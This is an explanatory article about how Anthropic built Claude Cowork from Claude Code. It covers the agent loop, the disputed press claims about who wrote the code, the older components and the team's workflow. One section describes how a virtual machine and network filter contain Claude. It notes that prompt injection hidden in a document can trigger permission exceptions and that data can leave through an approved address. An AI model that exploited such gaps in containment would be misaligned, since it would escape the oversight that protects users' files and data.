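# How Anthropic built Claude Cowork in a week and a half with code written by Claude Code

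## What Claude Code and Cowork are

Claude Cowork is an AI agent for office work. It sorts files, builds spreadsheets, drafts reports and does similar tasks on a user's own computer. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, released it on 12 January 2026. Cowork grew out of Claude Code, an older Anthropic product for programmers that reads, writes and runs computer code on instruction. Anthropic's staff said that a small team made Cowork in about a week and a half, and that Claude Code wrote all or nearly all of the code. The meaning of that claim depends a good deal on what the two products are, and on which parts of them are AI and which are ordinary software.

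### Model, harness and agent

The model is the trained neural network. Claude Opus 4.5, the model in use when Anthropic built Cowork, takes in text and images and produces text. If a user asks it to rename a file, it can write the right command, but another program has to run that command to rename the file.

That other program, the harness, is conventional software that gives the model tools for actions such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model as new text. An agent is a model and a harness working together on a task that takes many steps.

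Anthropic makes the same distinction in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems. The guide defines the harness as whatever enables a model to act as an agent, and gives Claude Code as the example. It adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, has much the same definition. It says the harness calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. Some writers use "scaffold" for the model's instructions and tools, but Anthropic uses it as a synonym for "harness".

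When people say "Claude Code wrote it", they usually mean that a Claude model generated the code while the Claude Code harness let it open files, save changes and run the result. This shorthand is mostly harmless, but it hides the fact that developers can improve an agent in two different ways, by training a better model or by writing better software around the model they have. Cowork is mainly an improvement of the second kind. Felix Rieseberg, an engineer on the product, placed it in "the scaffolding space" in an interview for Latent Space's *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*, though he added that Anthropic also trains its models on Cowork "a little bit".

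### How Claude Code works

Anthropic released Claude Code on 24 February 2025 (Simon Willison, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, 2025) as a limited research preview, an early public version that it considered unfinished. The tool ran in the terminal, a window where programmers type commands. According to Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, it could search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, and send finished changes to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In early trials, it completed in a single pass some tasks that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more.

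Some coverage of Cowork's launch misdates the release of Claude Code. VentureBeat put it in late 2024, and SiliconANGLE (2026) put it in November of that year. The mistake probably comes from an internal release. According to *How Claude Code is built* (Orosz, 2025), which the blog The Pixel Pioneers reposted, the tool's creator, Boris Cherny, and the first team members gave their colleagues a working version in November 2024, two months after the first prototype. About 20% of Anthropic's engineers used it on the first day, and half did by the fifth. Anthropic released it to the public the following February.

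What Claude Code does with an instruction is to run a loop. In Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company divides the loop into three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests", tests being small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should. Claude might then go through the following steps:

1. It runs the tests to find out which ones fail.
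2. It reads the error messages.
3. It searches the project for the files that bear on the errors.
4. It reads those files.
5. It edits them.
6. It runs the tests again.

If a test still fails, the model starts another round from the new error message. Nobody has to script this sequence in advance. Each result goes back into the text the model sees, and the model uses it to choose its next step. The sequence can run to dozens of actions. A question about the code may require only reading, while a large reorganization may require a lot of checking.

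Bigger jobs often include a planning step between reading and editing. Claude Code has a mode in which Claude explores the project and proposes a plan without changing any files. The newsletter Product Tapas, summarizing an interview with Cherny, traces this mode to users who kept telling Claude not to write code yet. Cherny said he added it in half an hour on a Sunday night.

The loop ends when Claude judges that the task is complete or that it needs more information. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a request to add a "like" button to a website. Claude reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back something it believes works, though that belief is only as reliable as the tests. A person can press a key to stop Claude at any point, type a correction while it is working, or set it to ask permission before every edit and command.

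The model also has a limited context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. The instructions, the file contents and the output of every command all take up space in it. As the window fills, the harness replaces older material with a summary, and detailed instructions from early in a session can drop out. Programmers therefore keep standing rules in a separate file that Claude loads at the start of each session.

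Each session handles one line of work, but a programmer can open several. Each running copy of Claude, working on its own task, is called an instance. Instances that work on the same project normally get separate copies of its files so that they do not overwrite one another's changes. Like a human colleague, an instance adds its work to the project through a pull request. This is a proposed code change that its author submits for review before anyone merges it.

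### Why Anthropic made a version for office work

Nothing in this loop is specific to programming. Many computer tasks can be done by running commands, and an agent that can open files, write small scripts and check the output can fill in an expense report about as readily as it can fix a bug. Users discovered this themselves. When Cowork came out, Cherny listed on X some of the things people had been doing with Claude Code, and VentureBeat reprinted the list: holiday research, slide decks, cleaning up email, cancelling subscriptions, recovering wedding photos from a hard drive, monitoring plants and controlling an oven. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, adds theater tickets and tax returns.

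The same thing happened inside the company. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, a summary of Cherny's interviews, describes a data scientist at Anthropic who worked out how to open a terminal just to run database queries with the tool. The rest of the data science team followed within a week. According to Product Tapas, Cherny has also said that all of Anthropic's designers and its whole finance team were using Claude Code. He calls this pattern "latent demand", meaning that people who go to some trouble to misuse a product show its maker what to build next.

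Rieseberg dates the turning point to December 2025. He told Latent Space that over that month, staff noticed more and more people using Claude Code to manage expenses, fill out receipts or organize their notes, including some who weren't comfortable in the terminal. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* similarly reported that the tool's overall popularity took off over the winter, when developers and hobbyists had time to experiment with it.

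Anthropic gave the same explanation at launch. It wrote in *Cowork* (2026) that it had expected developers to use Claude Code for coding, and they did, but they soon used it for almost everything else too. The post has no figures for this non-coding use, and there are fewer anecdotes than there appear to be, because the same tomato plants and wedding photos recur across interviews. Willison, who was not selling the product, had also been arguing for some time before the launch that Claude Code was a general agent disguised as a developer tool. Rieseberg described another motive besides user demand, an older wish at Anthropic to move people from asking Claude questions to giving it tasks.

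Claude Code's packaging kept most office workers away. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, points to the word "Code" in the name and to an interface made for programmers. People who have never used a terminal are unlikely to start using one for tasks like tidying a downloads folder.

### How Cowork presents the same loop

The day after the launch, Every's *Vibe Check* (2026) described Cowork as a third tab in Claude's desktop app, next to the tabs for chat and code. To start a task, the user picks a folder in which Claude may read, edit and create files. The user then describes the task in ordinary language, such as turning receipt screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses or writing a first draft of a report from notes. Claude makes a plan, which the user can review and correct, and starts working through it. A sidebar lists the steps and files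 as the work goes on.

Claude also asks users questions. In Anthropic's tutorial for new users, *Cowork, a research preview*, the suggested first exercise is to have Cowork organize the desktop, and Claude begins by asking how the user would like things grouped. Anthropic encourages this more in Cowork than in Claude Code. Rieseberg told Latent Space that people tend to give Cowork longer and vaguer jobs, so Anthropic built in instructions for Claude to make heavy use of its planning and question tools, to keep it from working for four hours and coming back with the wrong thing.

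*First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (Willison, 2026) describes a launch-day trial of the loop on a task other than coding. Willison gave Cowork access to his folder of unfinished blog posts and asked it to find the drafts from the past three months, check that he had not already published them, and suggest the ones closest to being ready. Claude ran a command that found 46 files, made 44 separate searches of his website, and recommended three drafts. Willison called it a good response, but one of the three was a mistake because he had already published that text in the documentation for a piece of software and had never meant it for the blog.

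This small error points to a difference between coding and office work. A programmer's tests will often catch a bad edit and prompt Claude to try again, but office tasks rarely come with tests. Claude made the check Willison had asked for, on the one website he had named, and only Willison could tell that this was not enough.

When people asked Willison how Cowork otherwise differed from Claude Code, he said "not a lot". He described it as Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and a protective barrier that the user did not have to set up. The barrier is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside the real one and limits what an agent can reach. Programmers can judge whether a command is safe to run, but Rieseberg argued that a lawyer or a marketer should not have to. Inside a virtual machine, Claude can install the software it needs without asking them. The virtual machine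 does not protect the files in the chosen folder, because Claude has to be able to change them. Anthropic warned in its launch post that Claude could delete files if instructed to, and that it might misread an instruction.

### The launch

Anthropic released Cowork on Monday 12 January 2026 as a research preview, as it had Claude Code eleven months before. Cherny called it "early and raw", and Anthropic said it was releasing the product early to learn what people would use it for. Cowork ran only on macOS and was open only to subscribers to Claude Max, Anthropic's plan for heavy users, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Everyone else could join a waiting list. Sessions stayed on the user's machine and did not carry over to the web or a phone, and Cowork could not use Claude's memory of the user's ordinary chats. Subscribers on the $20 plan got access four days after the release, and a Windows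 version followed in February.

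## What Anthropic's staff said about the build

Felix Rieseberg, an engineer on Cowork, said how long the work took, and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said how much of it the tool had produced. Both spoke briefly and informally, and the press soon merged their remarks into the story that Claude Code built Cowork in a week and a half.

### Rieseberg on the build time

According to VentureBeat, Rieseberg confirmed on a livestream hosted by Dan Shipper, the head of Every, that the team had built Cowork in about a week and a half. Every released the recording on 13 January, the day after the launch, as an episode of its podcast AI & I. In the episode's chapter list, Rieseberg joins after 31 minutes, and a 78-second chapter titled "Why they built it in a week and a half" begins about five and a half minutes later.

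He was in a good position to know. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* calls him a product manager, but the podcast's notes call him a product engineer who helped build Cowork. When the hosts of Latent Space asked about his role, he said it was on the technical side.

Rieseberg also joined the discussion of the launch on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A copy of the thread is on frontpage, a site that mirrors the forum. He introduced Cowork as "my product" and wrote that Anthropic was releasing it "very early" on purpose and expected to change it quickly. Another user joked that it was reassuring to see one individual still making an entire product. Rieseberg replied that he had "a team of amazing humans and Claude", but didn't give the number of people on the team.

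The team took a week and a half to build an early, unfinished version for one operating system, which is a much smaller job than building a finished product. Rieseberg seems to have been open about this. The Decoder reported him saying that the release still had a few rough edges and that the team had made prototypes beforehand, a point he repeated more firmly in March.

### Cherny on who wrote the code

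VentureBeat wrote that the short timeline immediately led to speculation about how much of Cowork had come from Claude Code. Cherny answered on X, but reports differ on his wording. Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic used mostly AI to build Claude Cowork tool* (2026), a copy of a Mashable article, says that when someone asked him how much of Cowork the company had built using Claude Code, he replied "All of it." The Algorithmic Bridge's *Claude Code Coded Claude Cowork*, an essay from the day after the launch, quotes the same reply. The Decoder, whose report includes a screenshot from X, quotes him as saying "pretty much" all of the code.

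Cherny probably answered the question more than once, since the two wordings are hard to read as versions of a single post. "All of it" was public by 13 January, but none of these reports gives the time of a post or mentions the other wording, so he may have either softened his claim or rounded it up. Mashable embedded a post, but the copy now shows only a notice that it is unavailable.

The difference between "all" and "pretty much all" is small but not trivial. In a hypothetical program of 50,000 lines, 1% would be 500 lines, and a person could do important work in that many.

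In Mashable's paraphrase, someone asked what share of Cowork the company had built *using* Claude Code. Taken literally, Cherny's answer, "all of it", then means that the tool was used on every part of Cowork, which is a weaker claim than that no person typed any code. Most reporters took him to mean the stronger claim, and they may well have been right, since The Decoder's version of his answer is about the code specifically.

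### What Rieseberg told Axios

Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* contains the fullest of the early statements. The article describes Cowork as limited to Max subscribers, so it probably dates from the four days before Anthropic opened the product to the cheaper plan. Rieseberg again said the build took a week and a half, and that the team worked by "describing what we needed, letting Claude handle implementation, and steering as we went". He added that the team had spent more time on decisions about the product and its architecture (how the parts of the program fit together) than on "writing individual lines of code".

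This last remark is a comparison that would be true whether the team wrote a little code by hand or none, so it fits both versions of Cherny's answer. Rieseberg is clearer about design. He presents the people on the team as deciding what Cowork should do and how to put it together, and Claude as carrying out those decisions. Neither he nor Cherny suggests in these statements that Claude came up with the product or planned it.

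### How retelling changed the claim

Some of the changes happened within a single Axios article. The headline was that Cowork wrote itself, but the opening sentence cited Anthropic's engineers as saying the tool "mostly built itself". The article later included Cherny's "all" and Rieseberg's account of people steering, a role the headline omitted.

Other writers dropped the qualifications. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Coworks*, described the product as "written entirely by Claude Code". AI Agent Economy's *Claude Built Claude CoWork in 10 Days. Is Your Job Next?* makes the strongest claim, "Zero human code". Cherny's loose reply, "All of it", can be read that way, but "Zero human code" is a precise claim about every line.

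Urwin (2026) changed the claim in *Claude Code Puts Tech Workers on Notice*, writing that Claude Code was "able to design the entire application" in under two weeks. He later used Cowork as proof that Claude Code could make an application from scratch. His account contradicts Rieseberg, who had told Axios that the team spent much of its time on design decisions, and it leaves out the earlier prototypes.

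A few reports instead weakened the claim. Creative Collaboration's copy of the Mashable article says Claude Code built "much of" Cowork, a few paragraphs before it quotes "All of it." VentureBeat wrote "largely" near the top of its story and "possibly" near the end.

| Source | Build time | Claude Code's part | Who gave the build time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan, 13 January | About a week and a half | "Largely" used to build it | Cherny |
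| The Algorithmic Bridge, 13 January | About a week and a half, over the holidays; also 10 days | All of the code | Rieseberg |
| Creative Collaboration, 14 January | None given | "Much of" Cowork; also "All of it" | No one |
| VentureBeat | About a week and a half; also ten days | "Largely" used to build it; also "possibly" | Rieseberg |
| Axios | A week and a half | "Wrote itself"; also "mostly built itself" and "all" | Rieseberg |
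| The Decoder | "A sprint and a half", or about one and a half weeks | Almost all of the code | Rieseberg |
| thezvi | Two weeks | All of the code | No one named |
| Nolan, 24 January | About a week and a half | "Largely" used for the legwork | Cherny |
| Urwin, 4 February | Under two weeks | All of the code, and the design | No one named |
| Latent Space, March | A week and a half; also 10 days | "Wrote itself" | No one named in the introduction |

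The reported build times are more consistent than the authorship claims. "Ten days" is a fair conversion of a week and a half, though it sounds more exact than what Rieseberg said. The Decoder's "sprint and a half" is probably a garbled version of the same remark. Software teams use "sprint" for a fixed planning period, often two weeks, which would make a sprint and a half three weeks, but The Decoder gives the total as about one and a half weeks.

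It is unclear from the last column whether one or two members of staff vouched for the figure. Most outlets that named anyone named Rieseberg. Nolan, writing in Fortune, credited Cherny in her first report, but used the word "reportedly", which suggests she had the figure second-hand. She credited him again in her article of 24 January, without "reportedly" and alongside quotations from her own interview with him, so he may have confirmed the figure to her directly. But the sentence is a paraphrase, and she could also have carried it over from the earlier piece. The safest reading is that Rieseberg gave the build time and Cherny probably agreed with it.

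### When the week and a half began

None of these accounts gives a start date. If Rieseberg was counting calendar days and work on the first version continued until the launch on 12 January 2026, counting back ten or eleven days suggests that the work began on 1 or 2 January. If the team finished a few days earlier to leave time for checks, or if he was rounding down, it began in the last days of December. Thezvi's "two weeks" would put the start on 29 December.

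An early January start fits Rieseberg's account that staff noticed demand for a non-coding version in December. It fits less well with The Algorithmic Bridge's claim that the work took place "over the holidays", because most of the ten days were ordinary working days, though the period may include New Year's Day and the weekend after it.

### What the statements leave out

A week and a half is a length of calendar time, and it says little about the amount of work without some further numbers. Neither Rieseberg nor Cherny gave the following in the statements above:

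- **The size of the team.** "A team of amazing humans" is as close as Rieseberg came.
- **The hours they worked.** Four people working seven eight-hour days would put in 224 hours. Twelve people working twelve hours a day for ten days would put in 1,440. Both groups could truthfully say that they had built the product in a week and a half.
- **The number of lines of code.** Without it, there is no way to tell how large a program "all of it" refers to, or how much of that program was new.
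- **The commit history.** A commit is a saved set of changes to a program, with a date and an author's name attached. The history would show when the work began and how it progressed. It might also help to show which changes came from Claude, depending on how the team labeled them.
- **The computing cost.** Anthropic runs the model itself, and its staff can presumably use far more of it than most customers could afford. Another company trying to repeat the build would want to know how much they used.

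The Algorithmic Bridge, which is otherwise enthusiastic about the build, also questions how much of the work lay in human guidance, including the prompts, the context and the judgment about what to make. It suggests that even Anthropic's developers might not know. That seems plausible, because people rarely keep track of how often they correct a tool, and a one-sentence correction can save hours of work in the wrong direction.

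All of these claims also come from the company that sells Claude Code. Cherny has the most direct interest, because he runs the product and "All of it" is a very good advertisement for it. Rieseberg had reason to make his team look fast. These interests don't make either man's account false, and Rieseberg's caveats about rough edges and earlier prototypes add to his credibility because they make the feat less impressive. Reporters watched the same livestream and read the same posts, so their many articles repeat the same few remarks by these two men and add almost no independent support.

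Outsiders can inspect Cowork to see what Anthropic shipped, but not who wrote the code or how long it took. Soon after the launch, Willison had Claude Code take apart the desktop app, and it found that the app downloads a custom version of the Linux operating system and starts it with Apple's virtualization software.

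## What existed before the week and a half

Most of Cowork existed before the project that produced it. On The MAD Podcast in April 2026, Felix Rieseberg said the product's ingredients were simple. In the edited transcript, The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic Just Changed Software Again*, he names three of them: Claude Code, a virtual machine for Claude to work in, and some user interface to make the result comfortable for people who don't program. The full list is longer, because Claude Code had its own features and Anthropic had spent much of 2025 adding others around it.

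| Part | Role in Cowork | Earliest known date | Older than January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Reads the request and chooses each step | 24 November 2025 | Yes |
| Claude Code harness | Runs the loop and the tools | February 2025 (public release) | Yes |
| Agent SDK | Lets other programs use the same harness | 2025 | Yes, but its role in Cowork is unclear |
| Claude desktop app | Holds the Cowork tab | August 2025 or earlier | Yes |
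| Skills | Give instructions for particular kinds of work | October 2025 | Yes, except perhaps some for making files |
| Connectors | Link Claude to outside services | May 2025 | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Works in the user's browser | August 2025 | Yes |
| Virtual machine | Confines the commands Claude runs | 12 January 2026 for Anthropic's setup | Apple's part, yes; Anthropic's part, cannot be determined |
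| System prompt | Tells Claude how to approach office tasks | 12 January 2026 | New, at least in part |
| Task interface | Shows the plan, the files and Claude's questions | December 2025 | The design, yes; the code, cannot be determined |

### Parts Anthropic had already released

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 seven weeks before Cowork, according to the company's *Release notes*. Willison's launch-day screenshots show that model selected in the Cowork tab, so Anthropic did not need a new model to launch the product.

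The harness was older still. Anthropic wrote at launch that Cowork was "built on the very same foundations" as Claude Code, and Rieseberg told Latent Space that his team never thought about rebuilding the harness. They thought the new product should be Claude Code with additions, so on the first day they already had the loop, the tools for reading and editing files, and the planning and question tools. Anthropic also offers the harness to outside developers as the Agent SDK, a kit for building their own agents. Both the kit and Claude Code were available to the team, but the launch post doesn't mention the kit, so they may have used it or run Claude Code directly.

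The desktop app already had users too. An earlier copy of Anthropic's *Release Notes* shows that the company added administrator controls to it in August 2025. On 24 November, Anthropic made a more important change by putting Claude Code inside the app. In the announcement, reproduced by TestingCatalog, a site that tracks new and unreleased features in AI products, Anthropic said that users could run several sessions in parallel and that Claude would ask clarifying questions before working alone. So the Cowork team did not have to invent a way to use Claude Code without a terminal. The app already had one, in what became the tab next to Cowork, and Willison thought the two looked very similar.

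Three other features extend what Claude can do in Cowork, and all of them were available in 2025.

Skills are text files with instructions for Claude on how to do a particular kind of work, such as following a company's style guide. Anthropic introduced them in October 2025, and Every found that a user's existing Skills load into Cowork automatically. According to the launch post, Cowork also came with "an initial set of skills" for making documents, presentations and other files. Anthropic may have written these for Cowork or adapted them from earlier ones.

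Connectors link Claude to outside services. Anthropic has offered such links since at least 1 May 2025, when it published a post titled "Claude can now connect to your world". VentureBeat named Asana, Notion and PayPal among the supported services, and reported that connections already set up in the ordinary Claude app worked in Cowork.

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click and fill in forms. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* show that it rolled out slowly, to 1,000 testers in late August 2025, 10,000 in mid-September, all Max subscribers in November and everyone on a paid plan on 18 December. The December update also let users start a task in the desktop app and have Claude carry it out in the browser, so even the connection between those two products was 25 days old when Cowork came out.

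At least some of Cowork's system prompt must have been new, since it prepares Claude for a different job from Claude Code's. Anthropic tests Claude Code mainly on programming tasks and Cowork on the kind of work done in a finance department or a law office. The system prompt is the text that the harness gives the model before the user's request, and Rieseberg told Latent Space that it contains most of what makes Cowork better than plain Claude Code at certain tasks. A prompt doesn't take long to write, but the team has to run Claude on sample tasks to learn whether a change has helped, and Rieseberg said this tuning continued week by week after the launch.

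### What the virtual machine does

Claude does much of its office work by writing and running small programs. It might write twenty lines of Python, a common programming language, to turn a list of figures into a spreadsheet. But office laptops often don't have Python, and the employer may not let anyone install it. Rieseberg said Claude would be far less effective without Python and Node.js, another common programming tool. In a virtual machine, Claude can install both, along with anything else it needs, without changing the user's own system.

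The same machine limits what those programs can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes the version that shipped at launch as a complete Linux computer in software, with its own kernel (the core of an operating system), file system and list of running programs. On the real computer, it could access only the folder the user had chosen and a settings folder called .claude. The user's stored passwords stayed outside it.

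Willison noticed the effect of this before he knew the cause. He had given Cowork his blog-drafts folder, but the command Claude ran looked for the files in /sessions/zealous-bold-ramanujan/mnt/blog-drafts, which did not exist on his Mac. Cowork had attached, or "mounted", the real folder there inside the virtual machine. If Claude had mistakenly tried to delete the contents of his Documents folder, it would not have found the folder, but deleting anything in blog-drafts would have deleted his actual files.

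A network filter similarly restricts internet traffic to approved addresses. Data can still get out through an approved address, and an outside researcher later showed how.

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each risky command, but Anthropic's own data gave it little reason to rely on that method for Cowork. Users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Anthropic had since added a lighter barrier to Claude Code that blocks network access by default and lets Claude change files only within the project, which cut the number of requests by 84%. But a program outside that barrier still determines whether to apply it to each command, and a tired user or a malicious instruction hidden in a document can cause the program to make an exception. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside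 it could let a command through.

In this arrangement, Cowork stopped working altogether if the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude could not even help find the fault. Anthropic later moved the loop out of the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes a design in which Claude's conversation and its reading and writing of files run directly on the user's computer, under a system of permissions. Only shell commands and the programs Claude writes run in the virtual machine.

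How much of the virtual machine the team built in January is unclear, but much of it came from elsewhere. Apple's Virtualization framework, which is part of macOS, creates and runs the machine. Rieseberg said that starting one takes fairly simple code, though the code grows as developers handle unusual cases. The day after the launch, Willison, writing as simonw (2026), reported in *Linux Container Environment Report* that the machine runs Ubuntu 22.04, a widely used version of Linux. Anthropic also had experience confining Claude on its own servers, where the chat product runs code in temporary containers.

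Anthropic still had to prepare the Linux system, attach the right folders, filter the network and connect it all to the app. Rieseberg's April account suggests the team did this during the sprint, because he goes straight from the deadline to giving Claude Code a virtual machine. But he was summarizing, and one of the earlier prototypes may already have had one. At launch, VentureBeat quoted Boris Cherny as saying Cowork had "a number of novel UX and safety features" (UX means user experience). The virtual machine is the most likely new safety feature, since neither Claude Code nor the chat product had put a full one on a user's computer.

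### The earlier prototypes

The task interface's history is better documented because outsiders saw it before the launch. On 8 December 2025 TestingCatalog reported that unreleased builds of Claude's app contained a switch between ordinary chat and an "agent mode". On 16 December it described five starting points for tasks (Research, Analyze, Write, Build and Do More) and a sidebar that tracked Claude's progress and listed the materials it was using. By the time TestingCatalog published *Early look at Claude Tasks Mode from Anthropic*, also in December, people inside Anthropic could send the interface real tasks. Claude first asked them questions, then drew up a plan they could edit while it worked, and used Skills and connectors to carry out the plan.

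That closely matches Cowork. Willison's screenshots from 12 January show a right-hand panel with sections for progress, finished items and context, and a list of connectors and working files. The switch had become a tab, and Willison described starting with a plain prompt and an optional folder but didn't mention the five starting points. The team seems to have kept the panel and left out much of the rest. Similar screens don't prove that the team kept the same code, since it could have rewritten the panel quickly with Claude Code. But the design was settled enough for staff to use it several weeks before the launch.

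These reports are useful because they don't depend on anyone's memory. Rieseberg's account agrees with them and goes back further. He told Latent Space in March 2026 that Anthropic had spent "easily a year and a half" making many prototypes to move people from asking Claude questions to giving it tasks. Counting back from the interview, that means they began in about September 2024, around the time of the first Claude Code prototype. He said Cowork came from picking the right pieces out of these prototypes, and he called this an important qualifier to the ten-day figure.

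Skills, one of the parts Anthropic used to build Cowork, came from one of the earlier prototypes. Rieseberg said that a colleague, Barry, had tried out a version of the agent in the desktop app for people who didn't want to write code, and that it looked a lot like Cowork. The obvious use was data analysis, so the developers wanted to connect it to Anthropic's data warehouse, where the company keeps its usage figures. Instead of building a special tool, they wrote Claude a short text file explaining where the data was and how to query it. This worked so well that they tried the same method on other tasks, and the method became Skills. Anthropic released Skills in October 2025 and used them in Cowork three months later.

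Rieseberg compared the build to making a website with React, a free library of ready-made code for web pages. A site made with React in a weekend still counts as made in a weekend, despite the years other people spent on React. The comparison works well for Claude Code, which any outside company could also have built on, but less well for Anthropic's failed and half-finished prototypes, which were private. Anthropic's staff had already learned something about what to build from those prototypes, and a competitor starting on the same day with the same tools would have had to learn it for itself.

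The Decoder inferred at the time that Rieseberg's week and a half probably referred mainly to work on the front end, the part of a program that users see and click on, because Claude Code supplied such a large foundation. That is about half right. The engine certainly existed already, but the virtual machine and the system prompt, which account for a good deal of the difference between Cowork and Claude Code, are not front-end work. A large part of the front end had also been on Anthropic's own screens since December.

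### From a folder of receipts to a spreadsheet

One of Anthropic's launch examples, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Code-like for general computing* (2026), was filling out an expense report from a folder full of receipt photos. Suppose a consultant comes home from a trip with 40 such photos in a folder called Receipts. In the launch version of Cowork, the work might go like this:

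1. **She opens the Cowork tab, picks the folder and asks for a spreadsheet of her expenses by category.** The desktop app is old. The tab is new, with a design that dates at least partly from December.
2. **The app starts the virtual machine and attaches the Receipts folder to it.** Apple's software is old, and Anthropic's setup around it cannot be dated.
3. **The harness sends her request to the model, together with the system prompt.** The harness is old and the prompt is at least partly new.
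4. **Claude asks whether to convert the foreign receipts into dollars.** The question tool comes from Claude Code. The instruction to use it often is in Cowork's system prompt.
5. **Claude writes a plan, and the steps appear in the side panel.** The planning tool is also from Claude Code, and the panel is the one seen in December.
6. **Claude looks at the photos and notes the merchant, date and amount on each.** This is the work of Opus 4.5.
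7. **Claude reads the instructions for making spreadsheets, writes a short program to put the 40 entries into a file, and runs it.** The instructions are a skill, an old format whose contents here may be new. The program runs inside the virtual machine.
8. **Claude opens the file, checks that the rows add up to the total, and fixes any mistake it finds.** This is the ordinary Claude Code loop.
9. **The spreadsheet appears in her Receipts folder.** Claude saved it inside the virtual machine, but the folder is shared, so she can open it on her Mac like any other file.

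If she also had to enter the expenses on her employer's website, Claude in Chrome could do that, and it is old as well.

The old parts do all the reading, calculating and checking. Someone comfortable with a terminal could have opened Claude Code in the same folder in December and typed the same request, and some people were already using it for receipts. Cowork gave the consultant a way to start without a terminal, a machine where Claude could work without asking her about each command, a panel where she could follow along, and a prompt that made Claude more likely to ask about the dollars. These additions matter if she would otherwise have typed in 40 receipts by hand.

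### What the build time covers

Rieseberg gave the clearest account of the ten days in April. He said his team met ten days before the release and agreed that they should probably put something out, but still had to decide what it was, what it would look like and what it could do. That puts the meeting on about Friday 2 January, which fits the estimate from his earlier remarks.

Rieseberg also said that the deadline came from Cherny, who told him he should ship something, probably by Friday. Rieseberg bargained for Monday so that he would have the weekend. The team then had to choose a first version that it could finish by that date. The week and a half is therefore a poor measure of how much work Cowork required. If the deadline had been three weeks later, the same people would presumably have taken about a month and released something more complete.

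The week and a half therefore covers assembling a product from mostly existing parts, writing the missing ones, and preparing the result for an early release. It excludes the earlier work on the harness, the browser extension, Skills and the prototypes. Rieseberg said in April that it would be inaccurate to claim he had started the project without any preparation.

But most software teams also choose parts and join them together. Few write their own database or web browser, and a company that spent six months turning existing components into a product would not usually describe the work as only assembly. Rieseberg thinks this work now takes less effort. He told Latent Space that rebuilding the basic components has little value, and that effort is saved in working out how to put the "Lego pieces" together in a way that makes sense to users. Previously, a product manager would interview customers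 and write a specification, and a designer would draw it up, before anyone built it. Now his team can build several versions and compare them.

The reply is partly convincing. In a week and a half, less than an ordinary two-week planning period, Anthropic built a product that people could pay for. But the reply doesn't show how much of the speed came from Claude Code. The pieces were unusually easy to join because Anthropic had made nearly all of them and several already worked together in the same app. An experienced team with the same pieces and no coding agent might have taken a month, or three, but nobody ran that comparison.

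The Windows version of Cowork reached users on 10 February, 29 days after the Mac version, although the team by then had a finished design and the same coding agent. The team had to connect Cowork to Windows' own system for running virtual machines and control which other programs could talk to Claude inside the virtual machine. It was also improving the Mac version at the same time, so the 29 days are only a rough measure of the Windows work. Still, the gap suggests that the first build was fast partly because of how much Apple and Anthropic had already made ready for the Mac.

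## How people and Claude divided the work

Soon after the launch, Felix Rieseberg described his team's routine on X. "Us humans meet in-person to discuss foundational architectural and product decisions," he wrote, while each developer managed three to eight Claude instances "implementing features, fixing bugs, or researching potential solutions". His post, the most specific of the January statements about how the team worked, appears in Business News Orange County's *Anthropic says its buzzy new Claude Cowork tool was mostly built by AI* (2026), a copy of a Business Insider article.

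### Meetings and parallel instances

People mostly kept the decisions that no test could settle, such as whether Claude should work on the user's own computer or on a server. Claude can write code for either design, but people had to judge which one users would accept. Rieseberg told Latent Space that this was the most important choice for both the product and its users. An agent on a server needs separate permission for every service a person uses, and he said he didn't have the patience to grant all those permissions and keep them up to date. Anthropic could in theory copy a user's browser logins to its servers, but many websites lock an account when the same login appears in two places. He also wasn't convinced that everyone would want a copy of their whole computer in the cloud.

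After a meeting, each developer turned the decisions into tasks for several instances. In a hypothetical example, one instance might write the window where users pick a folder, a second might find and fix the cause of a crash, and a third might read Apple's documentation and recommend one of two ways to share files with a virtual machine. The developer would move between them, answering questions, testing finished work and sending back anything that was wrong.

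The developer's attention limits how many instances can run at once. Suppose an instance works alone for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of help. Each round takes 35 minutes, so one person can keep seven instances busy. If each needs ten minutes of help, the number drops to four. These figures are also invented, but they show why a range like three to eight is plausible, and why an agent that needs less help is more useful than one that only writes code faster.

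Rieseberg told Axios that the team steered Claude as it went, but didn't say how often. There is better data on GitHub's Copilot agent. Nadi (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, examined 7,581 of its pull requests and found that people didn't intervene in 58% of them. When they did, the median was two rounds of exchange, and the agent had done most of the work before the first one. Many of the interventions were small, focused requests, but some developers had to repeat a correction or start again with a new pull request. The sample also includes pull requests that nobody merged, so people may have ignored some of the 58%. The study suggests that agents can work with little steering, though the Cowork team was designing a new product and may have had more to correct.

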